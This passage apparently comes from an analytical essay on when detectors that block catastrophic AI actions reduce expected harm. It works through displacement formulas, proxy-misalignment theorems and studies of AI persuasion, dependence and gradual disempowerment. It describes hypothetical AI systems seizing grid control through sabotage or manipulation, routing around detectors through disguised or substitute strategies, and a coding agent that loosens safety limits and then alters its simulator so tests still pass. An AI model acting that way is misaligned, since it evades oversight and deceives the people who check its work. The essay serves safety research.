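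A model with frozen weights can still search within a task, for example by reading an error message and trying another command. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. The agent performed about as well when the experimenters transformed the grid without making it harder. They also found a rough map of the agent's and goal's positions inside the model, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. They still concluded that behaviour alone can't show what an agent's goals are. So for now, the pressure to displace is likely to vary with how developers train a model and how much they let it search.

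### When does blocking lower expected harm?

Suppose a system takes a harmful act with probability *b*, and the act does harm *H*. Before anyone blocks it, the act contributes *bH* to expected harm. After the block, a share *s* of that probability moves to other harmful acts, which do *rH* of harm on average. The rest moves to harmless acts or to nothing. If the block leaves the system's other activity as it was, then

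change in expected harm = *b* × *s* × *rH* − *bH* = −*bH*(1 − *sr*)

Both *b* and *H* are positive, which confirms the earlier rule that blocking helps only if *s* × *r* is below one. The probability *b* affects the size of the change but not its direction, so a detector for a very common act can do a lot of good or a lot of damage.

An equivalent rule, often easier to apply, uses *srH*, the average harm of whatever replaces the blocked act, with harmless replacements counted as zero. Blocking lowers expected harm exactly when the blocked act is more harmful than this average. A detector can therefore help even if some replacements are worse than the original act. Blocking a terrible act doesn't lower expected harm if its replacements are at least as harmful on average.

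The derivation would fail if the detector changed other things. For instance, operators might stop checking a system's advice because they know a detector guards against sabotage. Manipulation the system was already attempting would then become more effective, and *s* and *r* wouldn't capture the extra harm.

### One detector, two strengths of search

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser by how it changes the probabilities of different outcomes. The parameter *k* measures optimisation pressure. When *k* = 0, the optimiser leaves the initial probabilities unchanged. As *k* rises, the expected score never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability goes to outcomes that score close to the maximum.

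One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*. If option *x* has initial probability *p*(*x*) and gain *g*(*x*), the optimiser chooses it with probability

*p*(*x*)*e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*)*e*<sup>*kg*(*y*)</sup>

The sum runs over all the options. If they all start out equally likely, the probability of each is simply proportional to *e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup>.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system has three options. Force gains it 10 and does 100 units of harm, manipulation gains it 9 and does 120, and honest work gains it 6 and does none. A detector then blocks force completely.

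With *k* = 0.1, the system uses force 39% of the time, manipulation 35% and honest work 26%. Once force is blocked, it uses manipulation 57% of the time, and expected harm falls from 81.0 to 68.9. With *k* = 3, it uses force 95% of the time and almost never works honestly. Once force is blocked, nearly all of its activity becomes manipulation, and expected harm rises from 101 to 120. The table also shows what happens if manipulation does only 60 units of harm.

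| Optimisation pressure | Harm of manipulation | *s* | *s* × *r* | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.1 | 120 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 81.0 | 68.9 |
| *k* = 3 | 120 | Almost 1 | 1.2 | 101 | 120 |
| *k* = 0.1 | 60 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 59.9 | 34.5 |
| *k* = 3 | 60 | Almost 1 | 0.6 | 98 | 60 |

So the same detector can help with a weak optimiser and hurt with a strong one. The change comes entirely from *s*. Manipulation has a gain 3 higher than honest work, so after the block

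*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−3*k*</sup>)

If manipulation does 120 units of harm, *r* is 1.2 and the detector breaks even when *s* is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which happens at *k* ≈ 0.54. Developers who tested the detector on a weak model would find that it reduced harm, but it could increase harm on a stronger successor with the same three options, without any fault in the detector. If manipulation does only 60 units, *r* is 0.6 and the detector helps however strong the optimiser becomes, because *s* can't exceed one.

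Nobody knows the value of *k* for a real system, and it may not rise steadily with capability. The inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues found on hard tasks fit a low *k* better than a high one. If this pattern lasts, detectors for crisp catastrophes are more promising than the *k* = 3 rows suggest.

The formula may also understate *s*. It divides the blocked option's probability among the other options in proportion to the probabilities they already had, and ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a developer runs many copies of a system, and only some seek control over people. The detector mostly stops those copies, and they are more likely than average to turn to manipulation. An estimate of *s* based on how all the copies normally behave would then be too low.

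### Leaky detectors

If the detector stops only a fraction *c* of the attempts at force, and the system turns to something else only after force fails, the change in expected harm is −*cbH*(1 − *sr*). A detector that misses some attempts therefore has a smaller effect than a perfect one, but in the same direction. At *k* = 3, with manipulation at 120 units, a detector that stops 90% of attempts raises expected harm from 101 to about 118.

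The result is different if the system anticipates the detector. Suppose the detector stops one in five attempts at force, and a failed attempt gains nothing. The expected gain from force falls from 10 to 8, slightly less than the gain from manipulation. At *k* = 3, that small difference is enough to make the system choose manipulation 95% of the time, and expected harm again rises to about 118. With a weak optimiser (*k* = 0.1), the same detector lowers expected harm from 81 to about 73.

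Some leaks are systematic. Suppose force also has a disguised form that the detector never recognises, with a gain of 9.8 and the same 100 units of harm. At *k* = 3, blocking ordinary force raises expected harm slightly, from 100.6 to 101.7, because the system mostly switches to the disguised version. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* predicts this substitution, which makes *r* close to one. A commenter there is less worried about present chatbots, because the people who patch them know the systems well enough to write fairly general patches. Such a patch might also catch the disguised version.

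Harmful material that a filter misses during training may have a disproportionate effect. In two of the tasks that Williams and colleagues studied, a simulated therapy session and a political discussion, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter had classified as harmless.

### Costlier second routes

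In the example, a strong optimiser turns to manipulation because manipulation has a higher gain than honest work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a similar comparison in his essay series on the alignment problem. He asks whether an AI system's best "rogue" option, a plan to get power in ways people didn't intend, is better by the system's own standards than its best alternative. That depends on what success would bring, how likely it is, how bad failure would be, what the system would have to do on the way, and how good the alternative is.

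Suppose manipulation becomes harder, so its gain falls from 9 to 5, just below that of honest work. At *k* = 3, blocking force now cuts expected harm from 100 to about 6. At *k* = 0.1, the drop is only from 76 to 57. The detector helps more at *k* = 3 because a strong optimiser reliably finds the best remaining option, which is now honest work. At *k* = 3, reducing manipulation's gain by about 2.5 units is enough to keep the detector from increasing expected harm, even though manipulation still has a higher gain than honest work.

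These deterrents can come from the system's circumstances or from its motives. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which people prevent both by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. A lack of time can also deter a system. He points out that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Making grid operators dependent on a system takes years, so a system that pursues only this week's results has little reason to do it deliberately. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems with unlimited time horizons, but he expects people to want help with tasks such as growing a company over five years. A five-year horizon would also be long enough to make grid operators dependent.

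Making one route harder helps less when there are many others. Carlsmith argues that a superintelligent system with many easy ways to take over could probably find one that its inhibitions didn't rule out. The example shows a similar effect at *k* = 3, where one manipulative option with a gain of 5 gives an *s* of about 0.05. With a hundred such options and still only one way to work honestly, *s* rises to 0.83. If each option does 120 units of harm, the detector is back at break-even, even though each is less attractive to the system than honest work.

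## Check what the theorems say about unprotected values

An AI system can ruin something people value as a side effect of using the same land, money or attention to pursue its goal. Banning particular methods doesn't remove this conflict over resources. Several theorems describe what happens when a system optimises hard for an objective that omits or misjudges part of what people care about. These results have to be adapted before they apply to detectors, because a detector limits what a system may do but doesn't change its objective.

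### Attributes that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes, *x* = (*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>L</sub>*). People's utility *U*(*x*) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if cost(*x*) ≤ 0, where the cost is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *m<sub>i</sub>*. The designers give the system a *proxy*, an objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each of those. The system can take any path through feasible states that eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value.

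Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the service starts with one unit each of revenue and engagement quality and seven units each of diversity and well-being, and utility is their sum, 16. The system raises revenue and engagement quality together and lowers diversity and well-being together. Utility rises to 20 when all four attributes are at five, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a similar rise and fall, and every pair of attributes they tried as the objective eventually produced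 a loss.

Their Theorem 1 explains the end point. If the system settles on a final state *x*\*, then for every unmentioned attribute *k*

*x*\*<sub>*k*</sub> = *m<sub>k</sub>*

If the final state left some well-being above its floor, the system could still raise the proxy by reducing well-being slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so that state wouldn't be final.

A state with every unmentioned attribute at its floor may still be acceptable, if the floors are high. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be as large as anyone likes. For every utility level *u*, the set of states with cost(*x*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*x*) ≥ *u* must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than *u*. The condition ignores the floors. It holds if and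 only if, for every *u*, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is some level *B* such that

if *m<sub>k</sub>* < *B*, optimisation eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower.

The proof that compactness leads to the loss uses the same trade as before. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least *u*. If *k*'s floor is low enough, the system can start from that state, lower *k* slightly and raise a mentioned attribute, which takes the proxy above that score. Any state with a proxy score above it must leave people with less than *u*.

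Compactness holds, for instance, if each attribute contributes separately to utility and cost, each further unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed minimum, and the ratio of added utility to added cost falls towards zero as the attribute increases. These are fairly ordinary diminishing returns.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid this result. If the system must hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and the proxy matches people's utility under that restriction, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people. That requires protecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes. Alternatively, people can keep rewriting the proxy to mention whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes. This works if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

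### How low is the floor?

The level *B* in Theorem 2 depends on *u*, so a larger loss needs a lower floor. In any particular world the floors are fixed, and the loss may be small or absent. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows this with two features, happiness and beauty. Utility is their sum, neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states satisfy

2<sup>happiness</sup> + 2<sup>beauty</sup> ≤ 20

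A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with three units of each, people's utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with two of each, their utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in.

Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value. If utility is squashed into the range between 0 and 1, compactness fails, but the system still ends up in the same corner. Neth instead proposes a condition called Balance, which concerns the feasible states that are best for people. Theorem 1 supports the more modest conclusion that if each of those states keeps some unmentioned attribute above its floor, a system that settles down after fully optimising the proxy can't settle in any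 of them. People then lose something compared with the best they could have had, though they may still be better off than when they started.

### Objectives that mention everything

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an objective that leaves out some attributes, which Neth calls a subset proxy. Neth objects that there are other kinds of proxy. An objective might include the right attributes with the wrong weights, or track something that people don't value but that usually accompanies what they do value. Theorem 1 can cover the second kind, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with whatever it includes. It doesn't cover wrong weights, since no attribute is missing.

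Cross and colleagues studied this gap in what they call the attributes framework. People's utility and the system's objective both rise with every attribute, but they may imply different trade-offs. The feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, and their *frontier* consists of those in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any number *η*, some objective of this kind is guaranteed to bring people's expected utility to *η* or lower under enough optimisation pressure if and only if some point on the frontier gives them a utility of *η* or less. The proof constructs, for any frontier point, an objective that rises with every attribute and has its unique maximum at that point.

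Their example is an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has learned to optimize for the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some objective that increases with both is highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and customers are completely unsatisfied. Including every value in the objective does guarantee that the system moves toward the frontier, where it can't improve one value without reducing another. If people would be content anywhere on the frontier, wrong weights can't hurt them much.

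#### One misjudged state

Cross and colleagues get a starker result for a world with finitely many states *X*. People score each state from 0 to 1 with a function *f*, and the system has its own scores *g*. Training guarantees only that the two disagree on at most a fraction *β* of the states. An objective counts as catastrophic if enough optimisation pressure brings expected human value to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimiser does the work. Suppose that people don't score all states equally and give none of them a perfect 1. Then a catastrophic objective can pass the test if and only if

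*β* ≥ 1/|*X*|

The test must exclude disagreement about even a single state. The proof uses scores identical to people's, except that the worst state gets a 1. Any optimiser that searches hard enough then ends up in that state.

In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction, and two trains are approaching. The trains crash if both turn.

| Switches | Human value | System's value |
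|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people on three out of four states and still causes the crash. Twenty switches would have more than a million configurations, so the test would have to guarantee that the system disagrees with people on fewer than one in a million.

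The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. If people also use at least three different scores, a catastrophic objective must differ from their scores on every perfect state and at least one other. If 99 states in 1,000 are perfect, a test that allows disagreement on fewer than 100 states rules out every fully catastrophic objective, though less severe failures can still pass.

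Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world no such test is strict enough, even if it ignores small disagreements. They add a spike to the objective at the state people like least, and make it thin enough to escape the test. They concede that this objective is unnatural and that they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, not how often training would produce one. That frequency is hard to estimate even if we assume that training favours simple objectives, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe almost anything.

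*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, points out that guaranteeing the system's score is close to people's in every state would exclude the worst objectives. If the two scores never differ by more than *ε*, the state the system chooses can be at most 2*ε* worse for people than their favourite, because the system scores its choice at least as high as that favourite. According to the account, the guarantee probably could not be enforced, since a change at one small spot is enough to break it.

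### How much would designers have to convey?

Existence results don't show whether ordinary care in writing an objective is enough to make it safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this question by counting the bits of information that a safe objective must contain. The result applies to *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, and not to objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating people.

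The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot that knows nothing about its environment or people's wishes will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines, so a robot with a bad objective has to be competent to cause a catastrophe.

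Marklund and colleagues give an example close to the power grid case. A coding agent maintains a utility's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, and the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. They grant that designers can usually patch any one failure but, like Yudkowsky, think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

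Let *R* be what people want from each outcome and *R̂* the objective that the designers write. If a highly capable system that optimises *R̂* stays above the threshold *v*, then

I(*R*; *R̂*) ≥ (1/*a*) × KL(*v* ‖ *q*)

The left side is *mutual information*, the number of bits that the objective carries about people's wishes. The quantity *a* is the greatest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one given outcome. The quantity *q* is the average value that people get when a system optimises the best objective written without knowing their wishes, plus half the standard deviation. The last factor measures how far *v* is from *q*:

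KL(*v* ‖ *q*) = *v* log<sub>2</sub>(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))

They prove a simple case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. They sort the outcomes at random into 1/*a* groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which one when they write the objective, so it has to identify safe outcomes in every group. This takes, on average, at least KL(*v* ‖ *q*) bits per group, and multiplying by the number of groups gives the bound.

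Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, the last factor is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If *a* is one in 10<sup>15</sup>, it needs at least 500 terabytes or so. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But by their formula, needing even one terabyte to identify a safe outcome means that only about one outcome in 2<sup>8,000,000,000,000</sup> is safe. This could be true of random sequences of computer logs, most of which would be gibberish, but it seems much less likely to be true of the futures that a real system could bring about.

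The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another, or about which outcomes are attainable. But someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes form a cell and share the same value. They argue that the bound is as high as before if the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. That may be right for narrow cells, but a broad cell, such as every future in which the operators can still run the grid by hand, would be attainable in almost any environment, and the factor 1/*a* would then be close to one.

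#### Why a limited system can be useful

The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, which its authors call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty for moving away from the harmless starting behaviour, so the system chooses probabilities *P* for its policies to maximise

*λ* × (expected score under *R̂*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> spreads probability evenly over the best policies available to a system with no information, and *λ* is the optimisation pressure. The solution has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser. However few bits the designers can convey, some objective within that limit and some positive *λ* make the system do better than the harmless baseline. This requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better for people than others.

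As *λ* rises from zero, people's expected value at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the objective's scores and people's own scores across the starting policies. This covariance can be positive even for a crude objective, in which case a little optimisation helps. At high *λ*, the system concentrates on the policies with the highest scores, where a correlation that holds for typical policies may fail.

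The theorem doesn't determine which *λ* designers should choose. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. They add that limited data, model size and computing power prevent a trained system from fully satisfying even the objective its developers wrote. Real systems therefore aren't the perfect optimisers described in these theorems. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a model with frozen weights behaves like a perfect optimiser.

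### From objectives to detectors

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adding a detector amounts to raising the minimum value of one attribute, because it removes some of the states the system could reach. Theorem 1 still applies, so a system that optimises fully and converges will push the guarded attribute to its new minimum and every other attribute its objective omits to its old one. Under Theorem 2, the loss can still be arbitrarily large if an unguarded attribute can fall far enough, however many others people guard. But neither theorem compares outcomes with and without the detector, and the unguarded attribute may have fallen to its minimum anyway.

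In the railway example, a detector that blocks the crash leaves three states, so misjudging one state can now lead to a value of 0.4 at worst, instead of 0. The detector improves the worst case because the crash was the worst state. If people rated some unguarded state just as low, the worst case would not change.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers detectors that test trajectories, if the system treats a flagged trajectory as a very low score, but not davidad's scripted speech, which is a rule about actions. In the world they describe, detectors that catch only some unsafe outcomes help little. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and a system with an arbitrary objective is equally likely to choose any outcome. Detectors that recognise 90% of the unsafe outcomes raise the chance of a safe one from 0.1% to about 1%. When they block an outcome, the system's next choice is unsafe 99%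 of the time, so *s* is 0.99. If all unsafe outcomes are equally bad, the detectors remove less than 1% of the expected harm.

#### A shared budget with one guard

Displacement can be much lower when a system takes resources from several things at once. Let A be what the system's goal requires, C something that a detector can guard, and D something diffuse that has no detector. Each starts with 5 units of a fixed total of 15, and none can fall below zero. The system takes from C first, then from D once it can get no more from C. The detector prevents C from falling below 4.

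| Goal for A | (A, C, D) without the detector | (A, C, D) with the detector | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 0, 5) | (10, 4, 1) | 1 |
| 11 | (11, 0, 4) | (11, 4, 0) | 1 |
| 13 | (13, 0, 2) | (11, 4, 0) | 0.5 |
| As much as possible | (15, 0, 0) | (11, 4, 0) | 0 |

A system with a goal of 10 units takes 5 from people with or without the detector. The detector saves 4 units of C, but the system takes all 4 from D instead. A system that takes all it can get would empty D even without the detector. In that case the detector saves 4 units of C without increasing the loss to D, and the system gets only 11 units.

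If a unit of C and a unit of D are always worth the same, *r* is one and the detector changes nothing for people in the first row. With diminishing returns, it can help even them. If each attribute is worth its square root to people, C and D are together worth about 2.2 without the detector and 3 with it. Here *r* is about 0.62, because the first units D loses matter less than the last units C would have lost. If D had started near zero, its units would have been worth more than C's.

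The last row seems to conflict with the earlier example of force and manipulation, in which a stronger search brought *s* close to one. The system in that example chose one route at a time, so it hardly used manipulation until the detector blocked force. A system that takes all it can get already uses every route. *s* is high only if the unguarded channel has room for more harm and the system has a reason to use that room only after the block. If a system had already made the power grid's operators as dependent as it could, a ban on sabotage could not lead it to make them more dependent. But a system that needed only a certain amount of control, and had planned to get it by sabotage, would have left the operators' skills intact until the ban.

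## Judge how bad the unguarded harms could be

Suppose a ban on sabotage leads a system to make the power grid's operators dependent on it. Whether the ban was worthwhile then depends on *r*, here the harm of the dependence divided by the harm of the sabotage. No one has measured *r* for a pair of harms like this, but researchers have measured things it depends on, such as how far AI systems change people's minds and how often people hand their decisions to a chatbot.

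A diffuse harm consists of many small acts, so it would be misleading to compare one conversation with a pandemic. The displaced act has to be the whole campaign that replaces the blocked one, and how much harm the campaign does depends largely on whether people stop it. Let *w* be the harm it would do if nobody ever corrected it, divided by the harm of the blocked act. Let *p* be the probability that people do correct it, and *d* the share of the damage it has done by then. Then

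*r* = *w* × (1 − *p* + *pd*)

Suppose the campaign would be exactly as bad as the blocked act if nobody corrected it (*w* = 1), and any correction would come after 5% of the damage. Then *r* is about 0.1 if the chance of correction is 95%, 0.5 if it is 50% and 0.9 if it is 10%.

### Manipulation

A system that needs control of a grid could get it by persuading whoever can grant it. It would find out who makes the decision, give that person more reasons than they have time to check, and keep going until they agree. If the decision is hard to undo, the person's doubts a month later would make little difference.

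In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

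| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

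The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much text they produce. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. A cap on how much a system can tell people, like the one some of davidad's critics discussed, might therefore remove this advantage, but the system would still be as persuasive as an expert.

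The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the positions again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI persuasion raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation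 about four and a half months later.

This is fairly reassuring about campaigns that need lasting public support, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. It is less reassuring about single decisions. Suppose a utility's five directors all oppose giving an AI system control of the grid, and each changes their mind independently at the rates in the study. An AI persuader would win a majority 46% of the time, while a human who converts 30% of opponents would win one 16% of the time. Real directors would probably be harder to persuade, because they would talk to one another and have more at stake than paid survey participants discussing policy with a stranger.

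The experiments also measured persuasion in general. The researchers assigned each AI system a position and told it to argue with information, so the results don't show how well a system would do if it chose its own target and was free to deceive.

### Dependence

The grid's operators came to depend on the system gradually, as their skills faded and the utility stopped hiring replacements. Such dependence can take years to develop and still leave little time to act. Suppose a utility has 100 people who can balance the network by hand, needs 40 of them in an emergency, and loses 15% of those remaining each year. It falls below 40 in the sixth year. If training takes three years, new recruits have to start within about two and a half years, while two-thirds of the skilled staff are still there and nothing seems wrong.

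The best large-scale data concern personal dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had during one week of December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The study treats a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for these outcomes. Claude models did the rating, and over 95% of the ratings checked against a human's were within one severity level.

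Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory the chatbot had endorsed. In 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. The last two figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

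About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users relied on Claude for almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no other working source of support.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that disempowerment potential became more common over that period. The rise might reflect changes in the models, in how much users confide, or in which users leave ratings, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also can't show whether the chatbot made people dependent or people who were already struggling used it more. Finding that out would take a trial that randomly assigned people to heavy or light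 use and followed them over time.

The study provides even less evidence about the grid operators. It doesn't count the loss of a skill as disempowering if people can still understand their situation and act on their values, as when GPS replaced navigation by the stars. Its first step also filtered out purely technical uses. The low rate for software is therefore weak evidence that engineers aren't becoming dependent on AI.

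### Lock-in

Beliefs can become locked in when AI models learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from what those people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a formal model of this feedback loop. In the model, a community with such a loop and moderate mutual trust inevitably settles on a false belief.

A simpler example, with made-up numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a person and an AI model both give a false claim a probability of 60%. Each treats the other's opinion as fresh evidence, although it partly reflects their own. The log-odds of a probability *P* are ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), so both start at about 0.41. In every round, each adds a fifth of the other's log-odds to its own. After ten rounds, both give the claim a probability of 92%, although neither has received any new evidence about it.

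Now suppose outside evidence against the claim lowers both log-odds by 0.1 per round. This outweighs the loop only while the log-odds are below 0.5, a probability of about 62%. The evidence therefore corrects the belief if it starts immediately, but only slows the belief's growth if it starts two rounds later.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, and presents them as the first real-world evidence of the loop. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they don't establish that anyone converged on something false, since diversity also falls when people all learn the same truth. The drops may also have occurred because the new models attracted different users or encouraged people to use them for different tasks.

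Institutions can become locked in without any change of belief. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes much technological lock-in to coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines. His example is the width of railway tracks in Britain, which Parliament settled in 1846 after a long commercial conflict. The severity of lock-in depends on what becomes fixed. People can live with an awkward track width indefinitely, but lock-in is worst when they lose the ability to make later decisions.

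### How a slow route could end in catastrophe

Christiano (2019) gave an early account of such an outcome in *What failure looks like*, where he thought AI would probably not fail through a sudden takeover by a malicious system. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and this leads to a slow catastrophe. A grid run this way might have fewer outages every year while its operators lose skills that nobody measures. In the second part, training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly. A diffuse route may therefore end in a crisp catastrophe, which detectors might catch only after people had lost the means to respond.

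*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Wages have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, governments depend on taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

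AI could remove the state's need for its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. A state funded by taxes on AI companies then resembles an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. If machines also replace police officers and soldiers, there are no longer people in those jobs who could refuse an order.

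Attempts to repair one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for instance, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food, and that this could cause extinction. If it did, *w* would be about one even when the blocked act would also have caused extinction.

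### Objections to gradual disempowerment

An informal critique, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, disputes the economic step. It argues that even if AI does all the work, people will still own the capital and so receive the income, and that governments can tax any wages AI systems earn. The critique accepts that this could leave nearly everyone without power, but gives two reasons to doubt that the few people leading the main governments and AI companies would lose theirs too. These leaders could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

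This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is a weaker reason to lower *r*, because permanent rule by a few dozen people would also be lock-in and could be very bad for everyone else.

According to the same critique, slow harms are easier to deal with. An AI takeover may become visible only when it is too late to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would give people years to understand what was going wrong, with powerful AI to help them. On this view *p* is high and *d* is low, so *r* is well below one. The decay in the persuasion experiments and the low rates of severe cases among Claude's users also suggest a lower *r*.

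Jedlička makes a sociological version of the argument, objecting that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People threatened by new technology have often organised against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Countries also have different institutions, so a loss of control in one need not spread to all of them.

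But resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies would form a powerful group in favour of expanding AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

### Who could still correct the harm?

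Having years to respond helps only if the people who would respond still can. Their ability to respond differs between the three harms, and it affects *r* more than the speed of the harms does.

Manipulation leaves most of the people who could correct it able to do so. The experiments suggest that the deceived person may not notice, but rivals, journalists and colleagues can still argue back, and the effect tends to fade even if they don't. The exception is when everyone gets their arguments from the same few AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies controlling those models could then influence public debates by deciding which positions a model will argue for, even if both sides had equal access.

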